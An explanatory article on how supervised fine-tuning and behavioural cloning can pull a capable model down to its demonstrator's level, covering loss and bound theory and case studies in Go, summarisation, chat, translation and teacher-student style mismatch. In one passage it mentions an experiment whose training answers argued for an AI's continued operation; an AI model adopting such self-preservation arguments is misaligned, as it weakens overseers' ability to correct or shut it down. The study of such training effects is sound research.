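# When imitating demonstrations makes a capable model worse

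## What does imitation do to a learner that is already better than its teacher?

Imitation learning trains a computer program to act by giving it recordings of someone else doing the task. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robots, games and language models, often because showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a rule that scores it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that the method generally aims to reproduce behaviour, not to discover better strategies. This matters little for an untrained program, but it becomes a major drawback when the program can already do the task better than whoever made the recordings.

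### Terms and a running example

Suppose a company trains a language model on a tutor's written answers to quiz questions. The model is the learner, and the tutor is the demonstrator, the person or model whose behaviour supplies the training examples. Both have a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation, though the tutor's may be impossible to write down. For the language model, the situation is the question plus the text it has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

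Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts the learner's policy to make the recorded actions more probable. It usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the recorded action, averaged over the recordings. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning applied to a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that SFT gives every token in an answer equal weight, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler.

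The return is the total reward collected over one attempt at a task. On a ten-question quiz with one point per correct answer, a tutor who is right 70% of the time has an average return of 7. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the average action of a given policy in the same situation. This tutor averages 0.7 points per question, so relative to the tutor, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.3 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.7. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of using the tutor's, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

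### Why the best possible imitator is a copy

Take one kind of question. Write p(a) for the probability that the tutor gives answer a, and q(a) for the probability that the learner gives it. Over many recordings the average loss comes to

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

The first term on the right is the tutor's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the tutor is and does not depend on the learner. The second is the KL divergence from the tutor's distribution to the learner's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Lowering the average loss therefore means lowering this divergence, and the loss is lowest when the learner copies the tutor exactly, making the same mistakes equally often.

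Now suppose the tutor is right 70% of the time and otherwise always makes the same slip, such as forgetting to carry a digit. The learner starts at 90% accuracy and makes that slip in the remaining 10%. Its loss on the tutor's answers is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.76. If it were right only 70% of the time, its loss would be 0.61, the lowest possible on this data. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves the learner's accuracy from 90% toward 70%.

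| Learner's accuracy | Loss on the tutor's answers | KL divergence from the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 43% | 0.76 | 0.15 |

A learner that is right 43% of the time has the same loss as one that is right 90% of the time, and a learner that is right 99% of the time has a higher loss than either. Holding out some of the tutor's answers as a test set would not reveal the problem, because those answers contain the slip just as often. Detecting it requires checking the learner against the correct answers.

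*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) makes the same point in RL terms. SFT is equivalent to an RL update on the demonstrator's text with the advantage fixed at 1, so every token counts as a "gold standard". In the quiz, SFT gives the tutor's slip an advantage of +1, even though its advantage is −0.7 measured against the tutor's own average and −0.9 against the learner's.

This also holds for tasks that take several steps rather than a single answer. The probability of a whole recorded attempt is the product of the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that minimizing the log-loss summed over the steps of an attempt therefore fits the distribution of whole attempts. The paper also stresses that the demonstrator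 in its theory is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal. The field's usual word for the demonstrator, "expert", can obscure this.

### How far apart the two returns can be

A real learner only approximates the copy, so it matters how much its return can differ from the demonstrator's when the two policies are close. The standard starting point is an identity, the performance difference lemma, which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). Write J(L) for the learner's expected return and J(D) for the demonstrator's. Then

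J(L) − J(D) = the sum, over the steps of the task, of the learner's average advantage against the demonstrator.

The average covers the situations the learner itself reaches and the actions it takes there. On one quiz question it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 0.2, which equals the learner's lead. By definition, the demonstrator's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every situation. A learner that ends up with the demonstrator's action probabilities therefore loses any lead it had, or makes up any deficit.

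In longer tasks, the lemma concerns situations that the learner reaches, but the recordings cover those that the demonstrator reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that small errors can compound because of this mismatch. Suppose the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε, averaged over the recorded steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that the extra loss does grow with the square of T on some problems.

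*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the task's length, using the example of a learner that never recovers from a mistake. If its error rate is ε per step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), then loses that step and every later one. With an error rate of 1%, it loses an average of about half a step in a ten-step task and about 37 steps in a hundred-step task. Language-model agents face the same hazard because, in use, they build on their own earlier text rather than the demonstrator's.

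The picture is less bleak in more recent theory. Foster and colleagues measured closeness over whole attempts instead of step by step. For a demonstrator that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(D) − J(L) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded attempts and |Π| is the number of policies among which training chooses. Task length enters only through R and |Π|. In their experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once they had put returns on a common scale. For demonstrators whose choices are partly random, like the tutor, the guarantee improves more slowly, with the square root of n. It also presupposes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy at all. Where it cannot, as often happens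 when a small model copies a large one, Viano and colleagues still count compounding errors and plateaus among the known weaknesses of behavioural cloning.

These theorems limit how far the learner can fall short of the demonstrator, which is the natural worry when the learner starts out worse. The same kind of argument also limits how far it can be ahead. Foster and colleagues prove that two policies' returns differ by at most R times the probability that their actions differ at least once over an attempt, and that this probability is the same whichever of the two is in control. So the limit applies in both directions. It is a loose one for random policies, because two exact copies of the tutor would give different answers 42% of the time. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, leads to a version that does shrink to nothing as the learner becomes a copy:

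J(D) − R√(KL/2) ≤ J(L) ≤ J(D) + R√(KL/2).

Here KL is the divergence between the two distributions over whole attempts. For a single quiz question, R is 1. The divergence is 0.15 at the start of training, so the learner's accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 98%. When training reduces the divergence to 0.02, the accuracy must be between 60% and 80%, and at 0.0002 it must be between 69% and 71%. Training has therefore improved a learner that began at 50% and made one that began at 90% worse. The inequality also implies that, on a single question, a learner whose accuracy exceeds the teacher's by g has a loss at least 2g² above the minimum, and training removes this excess.

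A proof that a few demonstrations are enough to match the demonstrator therefore also proves that a few are enough to bring a more capable learner down to the demonstrator's level.

How much imitation harms a model in practice depends on how far training goes, and a small amount can help the same model. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares a mild run of SFT with an aggressive one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the mild run raised accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2%, while the aggressive run lowered it to 42.0%. The aggressive run also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.6% to 36.4%. The comparison varies the intensity of training and not the quality of the demonstrator, so it doesn't test the 90%/70% example.

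An exact copy of a demonstrator can only be as good as the demonstrator, but models trained purely by imitation sometimes do better. The claim in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator is therefore too strong as a general rule about trained models. The choice of loss also affects how strongly imitation pulls a model toward the demonstrator's level.

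### Three senses in which a demonstrator can be the wrong teacher

So far, the only problem with the tutor has been its low score. Demonstrations from an excellent tutor can also harm a capable learner, and finding a more accurate tutor fixes only the first problem.

The demonstrator may be less accurate than the learner, as in the quiz. The bound describes this case well because J(D) is low and the learner's return moves towards it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where training a strong student directly on weaker models' outputs holds it to a less capable policy and erodes general abilities it already had. Anyone with an answer key can detect the problem before training by grading the demonstrations.

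The demonstrator may also work in a different way from the model. A tutor might be right 95% of the time and reason with diagrams described in words, while the model has learned to reason in algebra. Copying the tutor moves the model away from a method it is good at, and until it masters the new one, it may do worse than both the tutor and its earlier self. The two-sided bound doesn't rule out this drop, because its interval covers every possible return once the divergence over a whole answer reaches 2. Two styles of writing a long answer can easily differ by more than that.

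*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, posted in May 2026, reports that Qwen models got worse on some benchmarks after training on Claude Opus 4.7's and GPT-5.5's answers to ordinary chat questions, even though both teachers were stronger than the students. A line fitted across all the pairs of models tested predicted a substantial loss even where teacher and student were equally capable, so low accuracy in the teacher cannot be the whole explanation.

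In the remaining case, the demonstrator is accurate but the recording omits the work behind the answer. The tutor fills two sheets of scratch paper, throws them away and hands in three lines. A model that copies those lines perfectly has learned to state a result where it would previously have worked one out. Its return can be far below the tutor's even when its divergence from the recordings is close to zero. This does not contradict the bound, because D in the formula is a policy that only produces the recorded text, while the tutor also did the scratch work.

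Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, observe that expert solutions to mathematics problems skip steps a human reader can fill in and contain none of the searching and backtracking in a reasoning model's own text. One geometry solution, for example, relies on an angle being acute without proving it. They report that fine-tuning an already trained model directly on such solutions makes its reasoning much worse. Verma describes a related failure in a search agent. The training traces showed people who searched, got thin results and searched again with a better query. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that it had learned what searching looks like but not how to judge when it had found enough.

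Adding detail to human-written solutions does not necessarily make them good training data. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), people usually write a solution after solving the problem, and present conclusions before the steps that support them. In the study, people rewrote solutions to 50 problems in increasing detail, with explicit reasoning and a length of about 3,000 tokens. Models trained on these solutions still scored much lower than models trained on text from a reasoning model. Missing steps may not be the only reason. Several people wrote the solutions and presented their reasoning inconsistently, so a way of working unfamiliar to the models could account for part of the gap.

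## Where have human examples turned out to be worse than the model?

Models have outperformed the people who supplied their examples in Go, in some kinds of summarization and, by several measures, in translation. These results support two claims about imitation. One is that it imposes a ceiling, so that a weaker learner improves only until it reaches the demonstrator's level. The other is that it can cause a loss, where a learner that could already do better than the demonstrator gets worse. In the quiz, the learner that started at 50% met a ceiling, and the one that started at 90% suffered a loss. Showing a loss requires testing the same model before and after imitation, and most of the best-known cases have no such test.

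### Go

Go is a two-player board game with a clear winner, so nobody has to judge which player is better. For *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. The other began with random play and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It chose each move by searching through possible continuations, then trained on the moves the search favoured and on the results of the games.

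The researchers tested how well both networks predicted moves in professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-trained one. A larger self-trained network reached only 51.3% after 40 days. But as in the quiz, the worse predictor performed better, and the self-trained network overtook the human-trained one in playing strength within its first 24 hours of training.

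Silver and colleagues show the human-trained player's rating only on a graph, so the closest exact figures are for a different program, AlphaGo Master. Master used the same kind of network and learning method as the self-trained AlphaGo Zero, but it started by imitating human games. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858 and beat it by 89 games to 11. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. The human games may not explain the whole gap, because Master also relied on board features that engineers designed by hand.

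The human-trained network may have been weak for other reasons. Its demonstrators were amateurs, and training on professional games might have let it become stronger. Each network also estimated who was winning, and the search depends on that estimate. When training the human-trained network, the researchers gave the estimate only a hundredth of its normal weight to avoid overfitting to the game results. A table in the paper shows that this network had a larger error in predicting who won professional games (0.207 against 0.177), although the main text describes its predictions as the better ones. If the table is right, some of the weakness may have come from misjudging positions rather than from copying weak moves.

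Both networks started with random weights, so neither had any skill to lose. The experiment is evidence that imitating humans limits how skilled a model can become, and DeepMind presented it that way. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the self-play method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) soon repeated the achievement in *ELF OpenGo* with an open-source program built on the same principles. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, using 50 seconds per move while they had no time limit. But it never fully mastered "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, so a program can be far better than people overall and still have something to learn from them.

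### Summaries

A summary has no final score, so researchers have to ask people which one is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its writer. These summaries were the references, the human-written texts used as the standard. The researchers fine-tuned some models to imitate them. For other models, they started with one of these fine-tuned models and hired people to choose between pairs of summaries. They then trained a separate model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the reward for RL.

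Judges preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained to imitate the references, only 43% of the time. Equal quality would give 50%, so the imitation model was slightly worse than its demonstrators, roughly as theory would predict. Judges also rated summaries out of 7. They gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model, 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size and 23% of the references.

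Part of the feedback models' lead came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, judges still preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, down roughly five points from the uncorrected figure. It is harder to correct for the judges' training. They had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, and the feedback models had trained on their choices, while the Reddit users who wrote the references were just finishing off a post. The comparison therefore partly measures familiarity with the researchers' criteria.

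The study also didn't test training on better demonstrations, because Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect as many high-quality human summaries. Their result shows that these particular summaries were a poor target, but we don't know from it how well a model would do by copying careful writers. The reference summaries in a second dataset, of news articles, were poor too, since the judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

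Once a model is better than its references, similarity to them is no longer a useful test. ROUGE, a standard score based on shared wording, agreed with the judges about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the copying models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance, on pairs from the feedback models. The probability that a copying model gave to each summary did no better. A team using only these measures could not have told whether its model was still improving.

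This is another case where imitation limited how well a model could perform. The models trained with feedback first learned to imitate the references, then surpassed them. The study does not report that imitation had weakened any of their earlier abilities.

More recent comparisons disagree about whether models still write the better summaries:

- Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human references with summaries from five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The source material included very long documents, sets of several documents and texts in 24 languages. Raters preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. People did better on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT and Claude did better on coherence.
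- *References Matter* (2025) found the opposite on 48 documents. Three master's students in computational linguistics scored four model summaries and five human ones for each document, and typically gave the models higher marks.
- In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the human summary was the specialists' first choice in 52% of responses, ahead of summaries by three models. Anthropic's Sonnet came second, with ratings close to the human ones.

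Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because raters gave a single overall verdict, which fluent writing can sway. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their own raters ranked the summaries by overall quality and still preferred the human ones, while the students in *References Matter* scored four qualities separately and still preferred the models. They also suggest that human writers often add true background information, which a fact-check against the source document alone counts as an error.

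The quality of the human writing probably explains much of the disagreement. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced the references in its datasets with model-written ones because the originals were poor. But when Liu and colleagues collected new human summaries for comparison, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. The 2020 result therefore still holds for hasty Reddit summaries, but not for human summaries in general.

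### Chat

The evidence for chat is much thinner. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes fine-tuning on 27,540 answers written by paid annotators. The researchers then compared the annotators' answers with samples from the fine-tuned model by hand, using 180 examples. They were surprised to find the samples "often competitive" with the human answers.

The report gives no win rate for this comparison and no indication of whether the researchers knew which answers came from the model. Even at face value, the finding is weaker than the ones in Go and summarisation. Successful imitation would produce rough equality, so the finding does not show that the annotators were worse. The comparison also omits the model's answers from before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning made them worse.

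The finding led Meta to shift its annotators' effort from writing answers to choosing between pairs of model answers, and the company collected more than a million such choices. This makes sense if people can recognise a better answer than they would have written themselves.

The more recent chat experiment with Qwen models did show a loss, but stronger models wrote its demonstrations, so poor human examples cannot have been the cause.

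### Translation

Of the four cases, only translation has a direct test before and after imitation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) first checked the human translations in FLORES-200, a well-regarded dataset. They had already used part of it to train their own translation model, ALMA. They compared the human translations with ALMA's and GPT-4's for 2,009 sentences in each of ten directions, between English and five other languages. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each translation against the original sentence, without treating the human version as correct.

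The result depended on the direction of translation. Into English, KIWI-XXL gave ALMA an average of 88.3 and the human references 85.3, and it scored ALMA higher on 73% of sentences. XCOMET also gave ALMA a higher average, 92.7 to 88.8. Out of English, both metrics scored the references higher than ALMA and, by a smaller margin, GPT-4. One flawed reference mentions a Haitian politician's "fifth CEP in four years" without explaining that CEP is an electoral council, whereas both models spelled out the abbreviation.

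ALMA learned to translate by imitating human translations, including some from this dataset, yet the scorers rated its translations into English above the human ones. This result, reported by Xu and colleagues, does not fit well with their argument that supervised fine-tuning inherently limits a model to the quality of its training data.

Those ratings came from software, which may have its own biases. The study's human evaluation compared two versions of ALMA and left out the references. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that one system in this annual contest came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower.

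The same contest provides better evidence that models can match or beat human translators. Professional annotators judged translations of difficult texts in 15 language pairs that had a human reference. The contest grouped together systems that did not reliably differ, and the human reference was in the top group for only six pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

How a human translation ranks also depends on who judges it and how long they take. Judges in the previous year's contest had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same English-to-Russian translations to 13 professional linguists, who took more than six minutes per passage and found about seven times as many errors. The linguists' overall scores put the human reference first, by less than a tenth of a point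 out of 100. When the researchers counted errors and weighted them by severity, the reference came third, behind the systems Dubformer and Claude 3.5.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may be more accurate than human translators, though still less fluent. This is almost the reverse of the 2026 summarisation result, where people were more faithful to the source and some models wrote more coherently. The same set of human examples may therefore be worse than the model's output in one quality but not in another. A translation model that imitated such references could become more fluent but less accurate.

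Purely human reference translations are also becoming scarcer. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. A model trained on such edited references would partly be imitating other models.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned ALMA on the best available translation of each sentence, using whichever of the three versions scored highest. The human reference scored highest only 17% to 27% of the time, depending on the language, so most of the examples came from ALMA itself or GPT-4. They then tested the fine-tuned model on new sentences, adding an older scorer, KIWI-22.

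| Direction and stage | KIWI-22 | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, before | 80.53 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Into English, after | 80.96 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| Out of English, before | 82.48 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Out of English, after | 82.57 | 82.42 | 92.54 |

Translation into English improved on all three scores. Translation out of English got slightly worse on two of them, the only measured fall in an existing ability in these four cases. The researchers estimate that a difference on KIWI-XXL or XCOMET must reach 1.24 points to agree with human judgement 80% of the time, and these falls were 0.24 and 0.22. The largest drop for a single language, 1.20 points on KIWI-XXL for Icelandic, was also just below that threshold.

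Poor human examples probably weren't the cause, because the researchers chose only examples that scored at least as well as ALMA's own translations. The examples also helped under a different training method, in which ALMA learned to prefer the highest-scoring translation of each sentence over the lowest-scoring one. Its average KIWI-XXL score for translations out of English rose to 85.74.

None of the four cases shows weak human examples making a more capable model clearly worse. The stronger evidence of harm comes from Mendes and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but the expert solutions in those experiments were correct.

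## Is the harm caused by a weak teacher or by an unfamiliar way of working?

The most obvious way for a model to get worse is by copying its teacher's mistakes, and there is some evidence that this happens. In *REL* (2024), Simonds and Lau fine-tuned language models on transcripts of people solving competition maths problems aloud. In early trials they left the solvers' algebra slips in the transcripts, and the models began to make errors in calculations they had previously got right. The paper gives no figures for this, but the effect is the same as in the quiz, where the learner picks up the tutor's habit of forgetting to carry.

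A weak teacher doesn't explain most of the measured harm. Models also lose ability when they copy teachers more accurate than they are, and they often lose less when they train on text they wrote themselves.

### Training on another model's chat replies

The most detailed test is the May 2026 study in which Qwen models got worse after copying Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers collected various models' replies to Alpaca, a set of general chat prompts, and fine-tuned other models on them, mostly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then gave each fine-tuned model 200 questions from each of IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU, MATH-500 (competition maths) and a set of Olympiad problems.

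Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, but some students did much worse on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, especially the harder questions. An MMLU answer is a single token, while the maths problems usually need a long chain of reasoning, so the damage seems to affect extended reasoning more than knowledge. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, but removing them made no difference.

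The researchers considered four explanations, the first being that weak teachers cause the harm. A student might pick up its teacher's general level of ability even from ordinary chat, because that would help it predict the teacher's text. The harm done by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 counts against this explanation. So does the line fitted across all the pairs, which predicts a loss unless the teacher is about 13 percentage points better than the student.

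The regression line's fit comes mostly from two Llama models, which are bad at maths and produce text that tends to harm other models. Without them, the correlation between the ability gap and the harm drops to 0.389, so the gap explains only about 15% of the variation in harm. Llama's text could be harmful because Llama is weak or because it writes differently from the other models, and the regression can't separate these explanations.

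The harm doesn't seem to come from surprising text pushing the student's weights around erratically. It was only weakly related to perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model and is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. When the researchers trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, the students lost much less ability than they did with the chat replies, even though the lists had higher perplexity.

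Fine-tuning might also act like random noise added to the weights, and the harm should then appear whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained each student on an equal mix of its own replies, labelled "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's replies, labelled "mode B". Maths scores fell only in mode B, so the student could still solve the problems with the same weights when prompted to work in its own way.

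This result held for two Qwen models when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that Llama-70B had trouble telling its own text from that of its teacher, the smaller Llama-8B. They do not know why this would matter only when all the weights change.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that imitation forces the student into a style of reasoning it is bad at using. A reasoning style here means a model's habits for solving problems, such as how it breaks them down, checks its work and lays out the steps. Reinforcement learning trained these models to reason only in their own style. Qwen models, for example, set out their maths in LaTeX and markdown and often format chat replies that way too, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama-8B's replies.

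The best evidence is how easily the ability comes back. The researchers took students damaged by Llama-8B's text and briefly fine-tuned them on chat replies the students had written before the damage. Performance usually recovered quickly, although the replies had nothing to do with the maths tests, so the ability must have survived. This doesn't prove that style was the problem, because training a model on its own earlier replies should pull it back towards its old behaviour whatever had gone wrong.

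Other experiments point more directly at style:

- The researchers began a damaged Qwen model's answers with text from the original Qwen. This raised its scores much faster than the same openings raised Llama's, so the openings were doing more than giving away part of the solution.
- Two Qwen3 models trained on replies without any reasoning, then reasoned as usual during the test. They lost less ability, as one would expect if the harm comes from changing how a model reasons.
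- During training, the researchers put ten of Llama-8B's replies in the prompt, then removed them for the test. The prompt already called for Llama's manner, so the student had less need to adopt it permanently. This reduced the harm to Qwen-235B and DeepSeek, but did less for Qwen-4B and Llama-70B.

The researchers describe these pieces of evidence as individually weak. One of their results also shows that "style" has to mean more than tone of voice, because models trained on their own replies written in pirate talk lost little except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of that style. The harmful change is probably in how a reply organises its reasoning, but the study doesn't identify which habits matter.

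Some of the damage may also extend beyond style. Allowing up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed but did not close the gap between the damaged Qwen-30B and the original, and reinforcement learning restored ability only in some cases.

### Changing who writes the text

Teachers differ in both what they say and how they say it. To separate the two, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, had different models rewrite the same GPT-4.1 answers. Some answers expressed concern for animals, and others argued for an AI's continued operation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

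The original model scored between 0.727 and 0.742. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered the score to between 0.571 and 0.604. Training on the student's own rewrites lowered it less, to 0.672 for the animal answers and 0.689 for the others, and rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B gave similar scores. A more capable teacher from the student's own model family therefore did little more harm than the student's own rewrites.

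In this experiment, the harm rose with how surprising the text was to the student. That seems to conflict with the chat study, but surprise may matter only when it reflects unfamiliar reasoning, which a list of numbers does not contain. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that their teachers differed in other ways too. The pattern also did not appear on a set of maths problems, where every version caused about the same harm.

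They found larger losses when Qwen3-32B trained on about 10,000 Claude Opus replies that applied a philosophy of impermanence. Its GPQA score fell from 0.70 to between 0.46 and 0.51. Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen's own replies to general prompts brought the score back up to 0.687. Claude Sonnet's replies to the same prompts did not prevent the loss, and the model scored only 0.389 in the one run they tried.

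Part of the loss came from questions the trained model never answered. In one run, it gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original. Allowing longer responses wouldn't have helped much, because the trained model either answered quickly or never finished. It also did worse than the original on the questions it finished. Unfamiliar writing cannot explain all of the loss, since the score still fell to 0.606 when Qwen wrote the philosophical replies itself.

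Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on programming with a stronger teacher. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, they trained Qwen3-8B on solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, and Qwen3-8B's scores fell. They then had the two models write each solution together. The teacher wrote the parts that solved the problem, and the student wrote the final answer and connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see". Small classifiers determined where each model's turn ended.

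| Who wrote the training solutions | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Teacher | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Teacher and student, half the solutions each | 21.95 | 11.85 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| Student, best of five attempts | 26.06 | 18.32 |
| Teacher and student, taking turns within each solution | 36.69 | 25.43 |

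Demonstrations from the same teacher lowered the OJBench score by 10 points in one format and raised it by almost 7 in another, so the teacher's ability can't have been the problem. But familiar wording wasn't enough to prevent harm, because scores also fell when the student wrote the whole solution after seeing the teacher's answer, perhaps because justifying a known answer is different from searching for one. The connecting phrases, which Huang and colleagues say include "wait" and "but", may also be more than style, since a model that writes "wait" may be about to check its work.

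These students were trained intensively, with up to nine passes through the data. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* shows that a smaller learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, can avoid much of the loss in general ability. But training intensity doesn't explain why demonstrations from different writers led to such different results under the same settings.

### Which teachers suit which students

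If familiarity matters, the best teacher for one student may be a poor choice for another. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues tested every pairing of 11 teachers and five students on maths. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 40.7 when taught by GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 88.3 itself, and 52.0 when taught by the much smaller Qwen-3-8B, which scored 82.5.

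For this student, a teacher's own score barely predicts how well it teaches, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. The correlation is about 0.5 for the larger Qwen-3-14B, so a teacher's ability does matter for some students. All five students were base models, without the later training that produces a polished reasoning model. The results therefore show which teachers helped most, but are weaker evidence of which would harm a model that already reasons well.

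The most predictable text taught the student little. The best solutions contained tokens to which the student assigned low probability but which it still ranked above most alternatives. Yang and colleagues measure this by dividing a token's rank in the student's predictions by its surprisal (negative log-likelihood). A second-choice token with a probability of 10% gets 2/2.3, or about 0.9. A fiftieth-choice token with a probability of 0.1% gets 50/6.9, or about 7. For a whole solution, they divide the average rank by the average surprisal. Lower ratios were associated with better students, with an average correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. Perplexity ignores rank, so it cannot distinguish a surprising but usable step from one that is foreign to the student.

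The same solutions can help one model and harm another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 maths solutions by Qwen3-32B. On GPQA, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 42.4 to 56.1, while Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT fell from 38.1 to 32.8. Both became worse at programming, Gemma more so. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's similarity to its teacher. But Gemma had also already learned to follow instructions, so it had more learned behaviour to lose.

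Their mathematical model suggests how maths training could damage other skills. The student first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. On a new problem, each demonstration adds support for the strategy it used, in proportion to how similar the demonstrated problem is to the new one. If training continues to its limit, only the strategies with the most support keep any probability. If none of these works on the new problem, the student's chance of choosing a valid strategy falls to zero, even if it chose one before training. The proof assumes that the training problems have no features in common, so it describes an extreme case.

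Several other experiments separate a teacher's ability from its usefulness:

- In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the best teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the worst student. The student picked up the length of Kimi's reasoning but not its performance.
- Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that small, undertrained teachers could improve larger students during pretraining, the initial training on general text. Making the teacher stronger sometimes reversed the gains.
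- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* used the model damaged by aggressive fine-tuning as a teacher. A student that wrote its own answers and received guidance on them from this teacher scored 46.6% on GSM8K, higher than both the teacher and the original model.

A better teacher can still make a large difference. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size that scored 88.6 and 68.8 for their summaries. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, a gap almost as large as the one between the teachers. The weaker teacher's student scored about the same as the untrained model. These students had under a billion parameters and started well below both teachers, so the result shows that a weak teacher can limit improvement, but not that it can reduce a model's existing ability.

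### Terse and fully worked solutions

A teacher's demonstrations can be unhelpful because they leave out most of the working. In 2024, Simonds and Lau compared training on two kinds of solution to problems from AIME, an American maths competition: official solutions that went directly to the answer, and worked solutions that included brainstorming, false starts and checks. Before training, GPT-4o mini scored 6.66% on problems from a later year. It scored 4–6% after training on up to 1,000 official solutions, but 18.89% after training on 100 worked solutions.

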